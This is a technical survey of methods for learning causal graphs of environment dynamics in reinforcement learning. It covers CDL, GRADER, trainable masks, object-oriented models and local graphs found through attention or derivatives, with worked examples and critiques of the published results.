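# Learning the causal structure of environment dynamics in reinforcement learning

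## The causal graph of an environment's dynamics

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Many agents also learn a model of their environment, which predicts what will happen next if they take a particular action. A causal dynamics model is one built around a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each part of the present situation to the parts of the next situation that it directly affects. The model predicts each part of the next situation only from what directly affects it. Researchers are interested in these models mainly because they hope the models will still predict well in situations unlike those the agent trained on, where ordinary models often fail.

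### Factored dynamics

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. At each time step the agent observes the state s, picks an action a according to its policy (a rule that maps states to actions) and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent normally does not know P. A dynamics model is a learned estimate of P, which the agent can use to plan or to generate synthetic experience.

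A state usually has components, such as the positions of several objects. These are the state variables. In a factored MDP the transition probability splits into one term per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = ∏ⱼ p(s′ⱼ | parents of j)

Here s′ⱼ is the next value of variable j, and its parents are the current variables (and possibly the action) that directly affect it. The formula means that, given the current state and action, the next values of the variables are independent of one another, and each depends only on its own parents.

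Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011; first published in 2003) illustrate the saving in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* with an administrator who looks after a ring of computers. Each machine is either working or failed, and its next status depends on its current status, the status of one neighbour and whether the administrator reboots it. Without a reboot, a working machine is still working one step later with probability 0.95 if its neighbour is working and 0.475 if its neighbour has failed. Two more numbers cover a machine that has already failed. A ring of 30 machines has more than a billion states, but 120 numbers, four per machine, describe its dynamics when the administrator does nothing.

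The factored representation was originally meant for planning. Guestrin and colleagues credit Boutilier and others with proposing it in 1995, and used it to compute policies for problems with over 10⁴⁰ states, taking the graph as known. Methods for learning the graph from data followed, including *Chi-square Tests Driven Method for Learning the Structure of Factored MDPs* (2012), first presented in 2006, and *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012), first presented in 2008. A second precursor is context-specific independence, which Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013) formally defined in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, a paper from 1996. A variable Y may be relevant to X in general but irrelevant when a third variable takes the value c, so that P(X | c, Y) = P(X | c). In the factory example of Guestrin and colleagues, a production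 cell may receive parts from any other cell, but an order for cylindrical parts narrows the sources to cells that have a lathe. This is the distinction between a global graph, which holds every link that can ever be active, and a local graph, which holds only the links active in a particular state.

### What makes the graph causal

The product formula alone describes only probabilities. To read the graph's arrows as causes, researchers treat the formula as part of a structural causal model. In this model, each variable has its own equation, which computes its value from its parents and a noise term for everything left out.

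An intervention replaces one of these equations and leaves the others unchanged. The notation do(X = x) means that something outside the system forces X to the value x. Deng and colleagues point out that a policy is a "soft" intervention, because it sets the action but still lets the action depend on the state.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular past episode if one thing had been different and all the noise had stayed the same. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a braking car to distinguish counterfactuals from interventions. "If I brake hard, will I avoid an accident?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about a counterfactual.

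In a model of an environment's dynamics, each equation describes the mechanism of one variable, which is how its next value depends on its parents. Causal modellers generally assume that mechanisms are independent modules. For example, oiling the hinge of one door changes that door's mechanism but not the next door's. If this assumption holds, a model with the correct parents should need updating only for the variables whose mechanisms have changed.

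### Two doors and a clock

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, explain the practical stakes with a robot in a room that has two doors, A and B, and a clock on the wall. The robot can open either door. Neither door affects the other, and the clock affects neither. Most learned dynamics models are dense: they predict every variable from all the variables and the action. A causal dynamics model applies a mask, a table of zeros and ones that switches inputs off. For this room the correct mask is:

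| Next value of | Door A now | Door B now | Clock now | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Door B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A dense model has ones everywhere, and one risk is that it relies on spurious correlations. Suppose the robot happened to open door A mostly in the mornings. The clock reading is then correlated with the door's movement in the training data, and a network that has not yet learned exactly what the action does can lower its error by using the clock to predict the movement. The correlation disappears once the robot starts opening the door in the evening.

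The other problem can arise without any correlation. Training adjusts the network's response to the clock only for the times that occur in the data. When the network receives a time it has never seen, that number still enters the calculation, so the predicted angle of door A can change even though the time has no effect on the door. Wang and colleagues mention this case and a similar one, in which door B is at an unseen angle and this makes the prediction for door A wrong.

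A dense model could learn to ignore the clock if it had enough data covering every combination of times, angles and actions. The causal model does not need that data because it does not use the clock in its calculation for door A.

The protection covers only variables that are not parents. If door A stands at a new angle, the causal model has to extrapolate like any other. Some environments also have no variables to mask. Wang and colleagues examined a five-by-five grid world in which heavier objects push lighter ones. Its designers had described the links as running only from heavy to light, but a light object against a wall also blocks a heavy one, so every object affects every other. Wang and colleagues concede that a causal model has no advantage over a dense one in that world.

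### Why discovery is easier here than elsewhere

A person could write the mask by hand for a room with two doors, but not for most environments. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) describes a perfectly specified graph as a strong assumption, especially when deployment conditions change. The agent therefore has to learn the graph from data.

Learning a causal graph from data is hard in general. If X and Y vary together, the data alone may fit an arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to X equally well. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) restates the standard result that, even with infinite data and under the usual assumptions, many existing algorithms recover only a class of graphs that all imply the same independencies.

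Time order removes most of this ambiguity. Causes come before effects, so every possible arrow runs from the present step to the next. The remaining task is to determine which of the possible arrows exist. There are twelve to check for the room above and 552 (23 × 24) for the robot-arm environment that Wang and colleagues also used.

One test is provably enough to decide whether a current variable has an arrow into a variable at the next step. For example, if the next angle of door A still varies with the clock reading when the action and all other current variables are held fixed, the clock has an arrow into door A. Any earlier event that influenced both must act on the next step through the present state, and holding the rest of that state fixed blocks all those routes. Methods differ in how they estimate this dependence with neural networks.

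The agent's other advantage is that it can act. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) gives conditions under which the observed frequency P(s′ | s, a) equals the effect of deliberately taking the action, P(s′ | s, do(a)). The two are equal if the agent randomises its actions, or more generally if nothing unmeasured influences both the action and the outcome, provided that every action has some chance of occurring. An agent that gathers its own data can meet these conditions. It can also break coincidental correlations, for instance by trying door A at all hours. But it controls only its actions. The robot cannot turn the clock's hands, so it must infer by watching whether the clock affects the door.

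### The usual assumptions

The one-test result depends on assumptions that recur across the field. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same assumptions as Wang and colleagues made three years earlier.

The first two assumptions are full observability, meaning that the agent sees every relevant variable, and the Markov property, meaning that earlier states do not help predict the next state once the present one is known. Together they rule out hidden common causes. Suppose an unseen event affected both the clock's present reading and the next angle of door A. Comparing the clock's previous and present readings would then reveal something about the event, and so help predict the door's angle. The past would carry information that the present state lacks, which would violate the Markov property. This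 argument works only if the clock's previous reading affects its present one, which is why Wang and colleagues also assume that every variable influences its own next value.

Faithfulness is the assumption that independence in the data always reflects a missing arrow. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives the standard example of a violation, in which two causal paths between the same variables have equal and opposite strength and cancel exactly. Exact cancellation is very rare, but near-cancellation can mislead statistical tests on finite data, and *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) notes that faithfulness can't be tested in practice. Cancellation is less of a problem in the one-step setting, because the test holds all the other current variables fixed and so blocks the indirect path. Redundancy is the more likely problem. If the state includes both a robot arm's joint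 angles and the position of its hand, either can stand in for the other, and a test that holds one fixed may detect no dependence on the other, even if the other is the true cause.

Whether variables can be assumed not to affect each other within a single time step depends on how often the agent observes the environment. According to *CausalTime* (2023), the assumption holds if sampling is faster than the causal effects, but many real recordings are sampled too slowly. One of Wang and colleagues' own environments conflicts with the assumption. The action recolours one object in a chain, and the change spreads down the chain within the same step, with each object's new colour chosen at random from a distribution that depends on the new colour of the object before it. The graph therefore has no arrow from the old colour of one object to the new colour of the next, although recolouring the first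 changes the second. The new colours also remain correlated given the old state and the action, which the product formula rules out.

*One Thing Leads to Another* (2026) lists causal stationarity as another common assumption, meaning that the mechanisms stay the same over time even if the values drift. The last assumption, which is easy to miss, is that someone has already chosen the variables, such as "angle of door A", and supplied their values. This choice limits how good the graph can be.

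### Two other problems with the same name

"Causal reinforcement learning" covers far more than graphs of dynamics. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into five branches, and learning a dynamics graph is not itself one of them. Two related problems are easily confused with this task.

One is hidden confounding in logged data. An agent that learns from records of someone else's behaviour may lack information that the other party had. Write u for the unrecorded factor. The records yield the average reward

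E[R | s, a] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s, a)

whereas an agent choosing its own action needs

E[R | s, do(a)] = Σᵤ E[R | s, a, u] P(u | s)

The two differ whenever the recorded action carried information about u. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) constructs an example from the video game Pong. A skilled player hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner trained on recordings with the opponent masked out overestimates the value of centre shots, and standard methods failed to learn an effective policy from such data. A graph over the recorded variables does not fix this, because the opponent's position is not among them. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) treats a related case, in which the unrecorded factor is the demonstrator's intent.

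The other related problem is finding the variables. A camera records pixels, and no one expects a useful causal arrow from one pixel to another. Kori and Russo therefore first turn images into entities with attributes, such as a red block and its position, and then look for causal links among them. Most methods for learning dynamics graphs begin at the second step.

### What a learned graph is for

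An agent can use the causal graph for more than better prediction. If the two doors do not interact, it can combine door A's movement from one episode with door B's from another to create valid training data without collecting it. It can ignore the clock when planning. It can explore where its actions make a difference, as Cao and colleagues' agent does, or practise skills that each produce a particular interaction between objects. In a new building with stiffer hinges, it can relearn how the doors move and keep the rest of its model. When it learns only from a fixed dataset, the graph may also keep it from basing its policy on coincidences in the data.

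## Learning one graph for all states

Most methods for learning a causal dynamics model look for a global graph, mainly in one of two ways. Some test each possible link separately. Others train the mask together with the model and penalize every link the model uses.

### One test per link

Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL; Wang et al., 2022) is the best-known method based on testing. Its central theorem is the one-test result described earlier. A variable sᵢ is a parent of s′ⱼ if s′ⱼ still depends on sᵢ given the action a and s₋ᵢ, where s₋ᵢ is all the current variables except sᵢ. To test whether the action is a parent, CDL conditions on the whole current state.

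As stated, the theorem shows only that a dependence implies a link. Deleting links requires the converse, that every true link produces a dependence, which the faithfulness assumption supplies. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024) proved the two-way version in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, showing that sᵢ is a parent if and only if the dependence exists. A perfect test would therefore recover the whole graph. With d state variables and one action, this would take d(d + 1) tests, one per possible link.

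CDL measures the dependence by conditional mutual information (CMI):

CMIᵢⱼ = E[ log p(s′ⱼ | a, s) − log p(s′ⱼ | a, s₋ᵢ) ]

The textbook definition of CMI compares the joint distribution of sᵢ and s′ⱼ, given everything else, with the product of their separate distributions. Factoring the joint distribution into p(sᵢ | a, s₋ᵢ) × p(s′ⱼ | a, s) and cancelling the common term gives the formula above, which is easier to estimate because it involves only predictions of s′ⱼ. If one predictor of s′ⱼ uses every input and another uses every input except sᵢ, the CMI is the average amount by which the first gives a higher log-probability to the actual outcome. It is zero for door A and the clock, because the time doesn't improve the prediction once the predictor has the action and the door's current angle. The CMI is in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

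### Getting every predictor from a few networks

The true probabilities are unknown, so CDL estimates them with neural networks. It trains d networks, one for each next value. Each network can work with any subset of the inputs, so the same network can make predictions with all the inputs or with one left out. Training a separate network for each case would take roughly d² networks.

The network for s′ⱼ first converts the action and each current variable separately into a feature vector. The mask sets every number in an excluded input's vector to minus infinity. The network then takes the largest value at each position across all the vectors, and a small final network turns the result into a probability distribution for s′ⱼ.

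Suppose the vectors have two numbers each, and door A's angle gives (0.3, 1.2) while the clock gives (0.8, 0.5). The position-by-position maximum is (0.8, 1.2). If the mask excludes the clock, the maximum is (0.3, 1.2) whatever the time is. Minus infinity can never be the largest value, so an excluded input has no effect on the prediction.

Training maximises a sum of three log-probabilities for each next value:

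log p̂(s′ⱼ | a, s) + log p̂(s′ⱼ | a, s₋ᵢ) + log p̂(s′ⱼ | parents of j)

The hats mark learned estimates. At each update, CDL picks the left-out variable i at random, so over many updates a single network learns all the leave-one-out predictions. The first two terms train the predictions used in the CMI formula. The third uses the parents found so far to train the model that the agent will eventually use. Wang and colleagues found that training was more stable when they included the third term in only one update out of ten.

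CDL holds out a tenth of the data for estimating the CMI, because a network can memorise coincidences in its training data, which would make a useless input appear to help. The method keeps a running average of the estimates and accepts a link if the average reaches a threshold ε. It needs a threshold because an estimate from finite data and imperfect networks is almost never exactly zero. The right value varies with the environment. Cao and colleagues, who reused the test in 2025, set it to 0.02 for an environment of colour-changing objects, 0.01 for a grid world and 0.002 for a robot arm.

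### Tests and strong correlations

A two-variable example shows how such a test can fail. Let s₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let s₂ copy s₁ with probability 0.95. The next value of s₁, written s′₁, equals s₁ with probability 0.9 and flips otherwise. The only parent of s′₁ is s₁.

Even so, s₂ predicts s′₁ well. The two match with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. A fair bit has one bit of uncertainty, and a prediction that is right 86% of the time leaves 0.584 bits, so s₂ and s′₁ share 0.416 bits of information. A method that tested only pairs of variables would accept this false link. Once the predictor has s₁, however, s₂ adds nothing, so the CMI is zero and the test correctly rejects the link. For the link from s₁ to s′₁, a predictor that has both variables is right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty. Adding s₁ to s₂ therefore removes 0.584 − 0.469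 = 0.115 bits, and the test correctly accepts this link.

Now let s₂ copy s₁ with probability 0.999:

| Information about s′₁, in bits | Copies with probability 0.95 | Copies with probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| From s₂ alone | 0.416 | 0.528 |
| Added by s₂ when s₁ is known | 0 | 0 |
| Added by s₁ when s₂ is known | 0.115 | 0.0025 |

The true link now has a CMI of only 0.0025 bits, or about 0.0018 nats, the usual unit in machine-learning code. This is below all three thresholds above, so CDL would delete the true link. It would also delete the false one, whose CMI is zero, leaving no inputs for predicting s′₁, although s₁ alone supplies 0.531 bits. A designer could prevent this error by always linking a variable to its own next value, as CDL's assumptions allow. But CDL could delete a true link between two different variables for the same reason, and this rule wouldn't prevent that.

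So the tests are weakest where the spurious correlation is strongest, which is also where a causal model would be most useful. Lowering the threshold helps only while it stays above the size of the estimation errors. The underlying problem is a lack of informative data. Only transitions in which s₁ and s₂ differ can show which of them matters, and 100,000 recorded transitions would contain about 100 of these. An agent that can change one variable without the other can produce more, and CDL rewards its agent for reaching transitions that the dense predictor predicts more accurately than the causal one. If the agent's actions affect neither variable, it has to wait for the two to differ on their own.

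### Classical tests and a changing policy

*Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022) uses ready-made statistical tests instead of predictors like CDL's. Its method, GRADER, is for agents that receive a goal state to reach, such as a stack of blocks with particular shapes and colours. GRADER applies the chi-squared test to discrete variables and the Fast Conditional Independence Test to continuous ones. Each test returns a p-value, the probability of seeing a dependence at least as strong as the one observed if the variables were independent.

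By the usual convention, a p-value below the threshold counts as evidence of a link, so a higher threshold gives a denser graph, but Ding and colleagues state that it gives a sparser one. The chi-squared formula in their appendix compares two variables in a two-way table of counts without holding any others fixed, so as written it would accept the false link from s₂ to s′₁ in the example above.

GRADER's derivation treats the graph as a hidden variable and seeks to maximise the probability of trajectories that reach their goals. This gives a lower bound with three terms. The first rewards accurate prediction, the second rewards good actions, and the third keeps the graph close to a prior belief about how common links are. If the prior gives every link the same probability q, independently, the third term reduces to a fixed penalty of log((1 − q)/q) per link, which is about 2.2 in natural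 logarithms when q is 0.1. A prior belief that links are rare therefore penalises them. In practice, GRADER does not optimise this penalty and uses the threshold of its tests to control how many links survive.

In each round of GRADER, the agent plans with its current model, adds the new experience to its data, retests every link in the graph and retrains the model. Ding and colleagues compared this with a variant that tested links only on data from a random policy. In their Unlock task, a door opens only if the agent stands near it and has the key, which random actions seldom achieve. The random-data variant learned a wrong graph and earned an average test reward of 13.8, against 64.2 for GRADER. In a simpler stacking task, whose graph has seven nodes, random data was enough to find the true graph.

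Ding and colleagues' theory gives weaker support for the same point. Assuming a perfect independence test, they show that if the distribution of states in the agent's data is close enough to the distribution of its goals, the expected number of wrong links is at most one less than the number of state variables. That bound still allows many mistakes in a sparse graph. They also name scaling as the method's main limitation, since explicit testing requires much more computation as the number of variables grows.

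### Penalising links

The alternative to testing is to learn the mask by gradient descent, along with everything else. In 2021, a year before CDL, Wang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction*, gave each possible link a trainable probability. For every prediction the model draws a mask of zeros and ones with those probabilities, and each variable's network receives only the inputs that the mask lets through. Training maximises

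E[ log-likelihood of the observed next steps ] − λ × (number of links)

where λ sets the price of a link. (The method has separate prices for links from state variables and links from the action.) The penalty is essential. A network can ignore a useless input at no cost, so the likelihood alone never gives a reason to remove one.

Gradient descent requires an estimate of how a small change in a link's probability p would affect the result, but a random draw jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful slope. The Gumbel method adds random noise, from a fixed distribution that does not depend on p, to log(p/(1 − p)) and switches the link on if the sum is above zero. When computing gradients, it replaces the sudden switch at zero with a steep but smooth curve, so the training signal can reach p.

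At the optimum, a link is kept if it improves the average log-likelihood by more than λ. That improvement is the conditional mutual information given the other inputs in use, so λ plays nearly the same role as CDL's threshold. However, a penalised model compares whole sets of inputs, whereas CDL removes one input at a time. For the bits that agree 99.9% of the time, using s₁ alone scores 0.531 − λ, s₂ alone scores 0.528 − λ, both together score 0.531 − 2λ, and neither scores 0. With a modest penalty, the model keeps exactly one of them. It should keep s₁, but the margin is 0.0025 bits, so a little sampling noise could make the model choose s₂ instead. It would then predict well until the correlation broke. CDL's failure in the same situation would be visible immediately, because its model would predict s′₁ no better than a coin toss.

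The harder problem is that one penalty has to suit every link. Suppose an obstacle affects a robot's gripper in one step out of a thousand, and including the link improves the prediction by one bit when it does. The average improvement is only 0.001 bits per step, so a large penalty will delete the link. A small penalty keeps it, but also keeps false links that slightly improve the fit for objects that move all the time. Wang and colleagues found both errors in a single graph learned for their robot arm. The graph included many false links for markers that drift at random in every step, and omitted the link between the gripper and a fixed cube that can block it.

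CDL has no penalty to tune, which they present as an advantage, but its threshold ε needs tuning too. Because ε is applied to an average, it also discards effects that are large but rare. For example, CDL found only some of the links from the fixed cube and from another that moves at random. CDL's practical advantage is that a user can try a different ε on the finished CMI estimates, whereas trying a new λ requires training again.

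Yu and colleagues make the more basic objection that no theorem connects sparsity with causation. That seems too strong in this one-step setting. If every combination of inputs has some chance of occurring and the usual assumptions hold, the smallest set of inputs that predicts as well as all of them is the true set of parents. With unlimited data, a small enough sparsity penalty would recover this set. With a finite dataset, however, there is no way to know how small the penalty should be.

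### How accurate the learned graphs are

Wang and colleagues compared CDL with trainable masks, using the same data and network design. Three of their test environments have a chemical theme. Each has ten objects with positions and colours, and recolouring one object changes the colours of others along a hidden graph. This graph is a collider (several objects affect one), a chain (each affects the next) or full (each affects all later ones). The fourth environment has a robot arm, three cubes and three markers on a table. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs. Accuracy is the share of all possible links that a method classifies correctly, and recall is the share of true links that it finds.

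| Environment | CDL accuracy | Mask accuracy | CDL recall | Mask recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| Chemical, chain | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 94.2 |
| Chemical, full | 99.1 | 97.7 | 91.7 | 79.4 |
| Robot arm | 90.2 | 84.4 | 61.2 | 45.9 |

CDL scores higher throughout, but accuracy makes both methods look better than they are because most possible links do not exist. The robot arm's precision and recall imply that about 135 of its 552 possible links are real, so a graph with no links would be about 75% accurate. CDL's 90.2% is moderate by comparison. It missed roughly 50 true links and added one or two false ones, while the masks missed over 70 and added about a dozen.

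Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each method its best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and can only be computed if the true graph is known. The comparison is fair because both methods had this help, but a user who doesn't know the true graph can't choose a cut-off this way and should expect somewhat worse results. The chance that a method scores a randomly chosen true link above a randomly chosen absent one can be measured without a cut-off. On the robot arm, this chance was 0.893 for the masks and 0.805 for CDL, so the masks ranked the links better overall, even though their best cut-off gave a worse graph than CDL's.

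Ding and colleagues compared GRADER with a mask-based version in a chemical environment with ten nodes and four types of graph. GRADER's average structural Hamming distance from the true graph was 2.4 to 7.0 wrong links, compared with 11.0 to 15.4 for the mask-based version. The masks classified 87% to 91% of links correctly, compared with 97.7% to 99.7% in the table above. The environments are not identical, and Wang and colleagues had searched for the penalty that gave the most accurate graph, but the gap still suggests that results for masks depend heavily on the set-up.

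Cao and colleagues (2025) introduced a way of collecting data based on how much influence the agent's actions have, and combined it with either CDL's test or trainable masks. The clearest gain was on the full chemical graph, where recall rose from 92% to 97% with CDL's test and from 79% to 90% with masks. GRADER still scored slightly higher on that graph, with an F1 score of 0.98 against 0.97 for the better of the new versions.

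These gains are less certain than they look. The paper's scores for CDL, the masks and GRADER match those in the original publications almost exactly, including the spread between runs, so they appear to have been copied rather than obtained from new runs. If so, the methods are being compared on different numbers of runs and, in GRADER's case, on a different version of the environment. For the robot arm, which had the most room for improvement, Cao and colleagues report only that the learned graph matches the true one to around 90%, about what CDL had achieved three years earlier.

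### Sharing links among similar objects

Testing every link separately becomes impractical when there are many objects. n variables have on the order of n² links, and each test must process all n variables, so the work grows as n³. Yu and colleagues' object-oriented causal dynamics model (OOCDM) reduces this work by assigning objects to classes and learning one set of links per class.

Their example comes from the strategy game StarCraft, with two marines facing three zerglings. Each unit has a health, a position and an action, which makes 15 variables. Ten of these need predicting, so there are 150 possible links between individual variables. At the class level there are only 36 possible links. Twelve are within a single unit, such as from a marine's action to its own position, and 24 are between units, such as from a zergling's position to a marine's health. With 20 marines and 30 zerglings,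 there would be 15,000 possible links between individual variables but still only 36 at the class level.

Sharing is valid under two symmetry assumptions. Objects of the same class must follow the same rule, and they must be interchangeable in their effects on others. For example, if two zerglings swapped all their attributes, nothing would change for a marine. Yu and colleagues prove that when these conditions hold, the true graph has exactly this shared form. They test each class-level link with CDL's log-ratio, which compares predictions with and without the whole link, and average the result over every object in the class. The computation falls from the order of n³ to N × m × n, where N is the number of objects and m is the number of attribute types across all classes. The model uses attention, which can combine information from any number of objects, so units can appear or disappear.

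Pooling should also help with rare effects, since a collision between any two units is evidence about all pairs of the same kind. But someone must supply the classes, and objects in the same class are not always interchangeable. In a room with two switches, each wired to its own door, swapping the switches changes what happens to door A, so the switches are not interchangeable unless the state also records which door each one controls. A shared graph would have to link both switches to both doors or link neither switch to either door.

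### Keeping a distribution over graphs

All these methods eventually settle on one graph. GRADER's derivation starts with a probability distribution over graphs, but it too narrows this to one graph before testing. When the data cannot separate s₁ from s₂, choosing one graph implies more certainty than the data support. Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025), in *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, therefore keep a probability for each link and draw a new graph for each prediction. A planner that simulates many futures then averages over many plausible graphs.

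They obtain the probabilities without any independence tests. They first train a dense model M, then measure how much each of its predictions relies on each input, using a technique called integrated gradients. With an all-zero input as the reference point, the score of input i for output j is

xᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂Mⱼ(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

This adds up the model's sensitivity to xᵢ as all the inputs grow together from zero to their actual values. For a purely linear model, it is the input times its weight. The method takes the absolute value of each score, applies a cube root so that a few strong inputs do not dominate, divides by the largest, and limits the result to between 0.02 and 0.98. This gives the probability that each link appears in a sampled graph. Because of the cube root, a link with a thousandth of the strongest score still appears in a tenth of the graphs. A second model then trains and predicts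 with masks drawn from these probabilities.

On Cartpole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the probabilities mostly matched the true graph, with one exception: the real link from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's next velocity received a low probability. Fixing a single graph made task performance 3.2% worse on Cartpole and 5.8% worse on Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object. Murillo-González and colleagues give no error range for these figures, which come from ten repetitions. They also tested the method on a real wheeled robot.

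The link probabilities describe which inputs a dense model relies on, so they are not evidence of causation in the sense of CDL's theorem. If the model has learned a spurious correlation, the spurious input will get a high score. Murillo-González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients were not designed as a causality test and call their model "causally-informed". The masking is also looser than CDL's. It acts on the output of a linear layer that can mix all the inputs, so switching off one entry may not remove the corresponding variable from the calculation, whereas CDL's masking with minus infinity does.

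Drawing each link independently also causes a problem with near-duplicates such as s₁ and s₂. The plausible graphs contain one link or the other, but if each link has probability one half, a quarter of the samples will contain neither and another quarter will contain both.

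## Learning which links are active in a given state

In many environments the true global graph is nearly complete, so even a perfect method for learning it may return something of little use. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) use billiards as an example in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. Any ball can hit any other, and the global graph includes a link wherever a collision is possible, however unlikely. With 16 balls, it therefore contains all 240 possible links from one ball to another (16 × 15). Yet when two balls collide away from the rest, only two of those links are active, and most of the time none are.

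A model that uses the complete graph is a dense model, but if a threshold or penalty removes the rarely active links, the model will mispredict the collisions that depend on them. A local graph avoids both problems because it can include a link during a collision and omit it the rest of the time. *ELDEN* (Hu, Stone and colleagues, 2023) found that at most 3% of the potential links between objects were active at any one time in three simulated household environments, so a local graph could omit nearly all of them.

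### Regions, contexts and local graphs

Pitis and colleagues define a local causal model by restricting the global model to a region of states and actions. The mechanisms stay the same, but their inputs can take only the values that occur in the region. Any link whose input no longer affects the outcome is removed, so the local graph is always part of the global graph, and shrinking the region can only remove links. For a robot with two arms that can touch, the global graph connects everything. In the region where the arms are too far apart to touch, the local graph splits into two unconnected parts, one per arm. An agent can then combine one arm's movements from one episode with the other arm's movements from another.

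Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the matching definition of independence. Let T be some of the current variables (the action may be one of them), with values t, and let r and r′ be any two settings of all the others. Within a context D, the next value of variable j depends only on T if

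p(s′ⱼ | t, r) = p(s′ⱼ | t, r′)

whenever both (t, r) and (t, r′) lie in D. The smallest such T is the set of local parents. For a billiard ball, D could be the states in which no other ball can reach it within one step, and T would be its own position and velocity. Boutilier and colleagues' context-specific independence is the case in which D fixes the values of certain variables. Allowing any region makes the idea usable for continuous quantities such as distance. Hwang and colleagues' examples include a home robot, for which objects in the next room stop mattering when the door is closed, and a heavy object that does not move until the push on it exceeds friction.

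One awkward consequence of the definition is that a region can be too small. Pitis and colleagues note that if a region fixes a binary variable at 0, that variable is constant there and loses its links. A region containing a single state fixes every variable, so its graph is empty. "The local graph of a state" therefore has to mean the graph of a small neighbourhood around that state. If the dynamics are smooth, the links in this graph correspond to the non-zero partial derivatives of the transition function, which measure how much each output responds to a tiny change in each input.

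Regions with the same graph cannot always be merged. Pitis and colleagues imagine two rooms, one of which has an icy floor. The floor never varies within either room, so it has no link to how things move there, but it does have one when the two rooms are combined. They prove that if two groups of variables are independent in each of two regions, they are also independent in the combined region exactly when the mechanisms are the same in both regions.

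### Thresholding attention

Pitis and colleagues' estimator uses a transformer, a neural network that represents the scene as a set of tokens, here one for each object and one for the action. Each layer updates every token using a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights in this average, called attention weights, are positive and sum to one, so they seem to show what each prediction depends on.

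The method first trains the transformer to predict the next state, with no penalty on links. For a given state and action, it then records the table of attention weights in each layer and multiplies the tables together, since information can travel from one object to another through a third. It reports a link wherever the product exceeds a threshold τ. After training on 40,000 transitions from Spriteworld, a simulation of colliding shapes, the method ranked true links above false ones almost perfectly. A rival design that blended several small networks with sparse connections worked well on simple artificial systems but did much worse on Spriteworld, where in one example it missed the action's effect on the shapes entirely.

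The threshold is the weak point. Pitis and colleagues chose 0.05 for Spriteworld by checking the results against the true links, which the simulator supplied, and 0.02 for a version of Pong by inspection. Because the weights sum to one, they also tend to shrink as the scene gains objects, so a threshold that works for four objects may be too high for forty.

Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, raise a more fundamental objection. A transformer can predict correctly as long as the attention weight on the true cause is above zero, and training does not require that weight to be the largest. The prediction depends on the weight multiplied by a vector of features. A weight of 0.04 on the true cause can be enough if its features are large, while a weight of 0.3 on an irrelevant object does no harm if later layers ignore its features. A threshold of 0.05 would delete the true link and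 keep the false one.

For their robot tasks, Pitis and colleagues replaced the learned mask with a hand-written rule that objects more than 10 cm apart do not affect each other. This worked for sliding pucks, but distance does not always show which objects interact. Lei and colleagues point out that in traffic, a car far ahead can matter while a nearby car in the opposite lane does not.

### Derivatives of the dynamics model

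Hu and colleagues' method, also called ELDEN, measures the sensitivity of the prediction directly. It is based on the "but-for" test used in law: one thing causes another if the second would not have happened but for the first. ELDEN reports a link from variable i to variable j if

|∂p(s′ⱼ | s, a) / ∂sᵢ| ≥ ε

so that a small change in sᵢ would noticeably change the probability of what actually happened. A learned dynamics model stands in for the true probability p. Imperfect training can leave large derivatives for irrelevant inputs, so the training loss adds a penalty on the size of all the derivatives:

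loss = −log p̂(s′ⱼ) + λ Σ |∂p̂(s′ⱼ) / ∂sᵢ|

Derivatives do not exist for discrete inputs, such as whether a stove is on. ELDEN works around this by training on blends of pairs of examples, a technique called Mixup, which gives the model inputs between "on" and "off".

The formula can give a small derivative even when the dependence is strong, and better training does not fix this. If the outcome has two possible values and the model computes its probability with the usual logistic function, the derivative contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided but only about 0.01 when it gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.99, so the derivative tends to shrink as the model becomes more confident. For a continuous outcome with a normal distribution, the derivative is zero whenever the outcome equals the predicted mean. Whether the derivative exceeds a fixed threshold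 therefore depends partly on the model's confidence and on chance.

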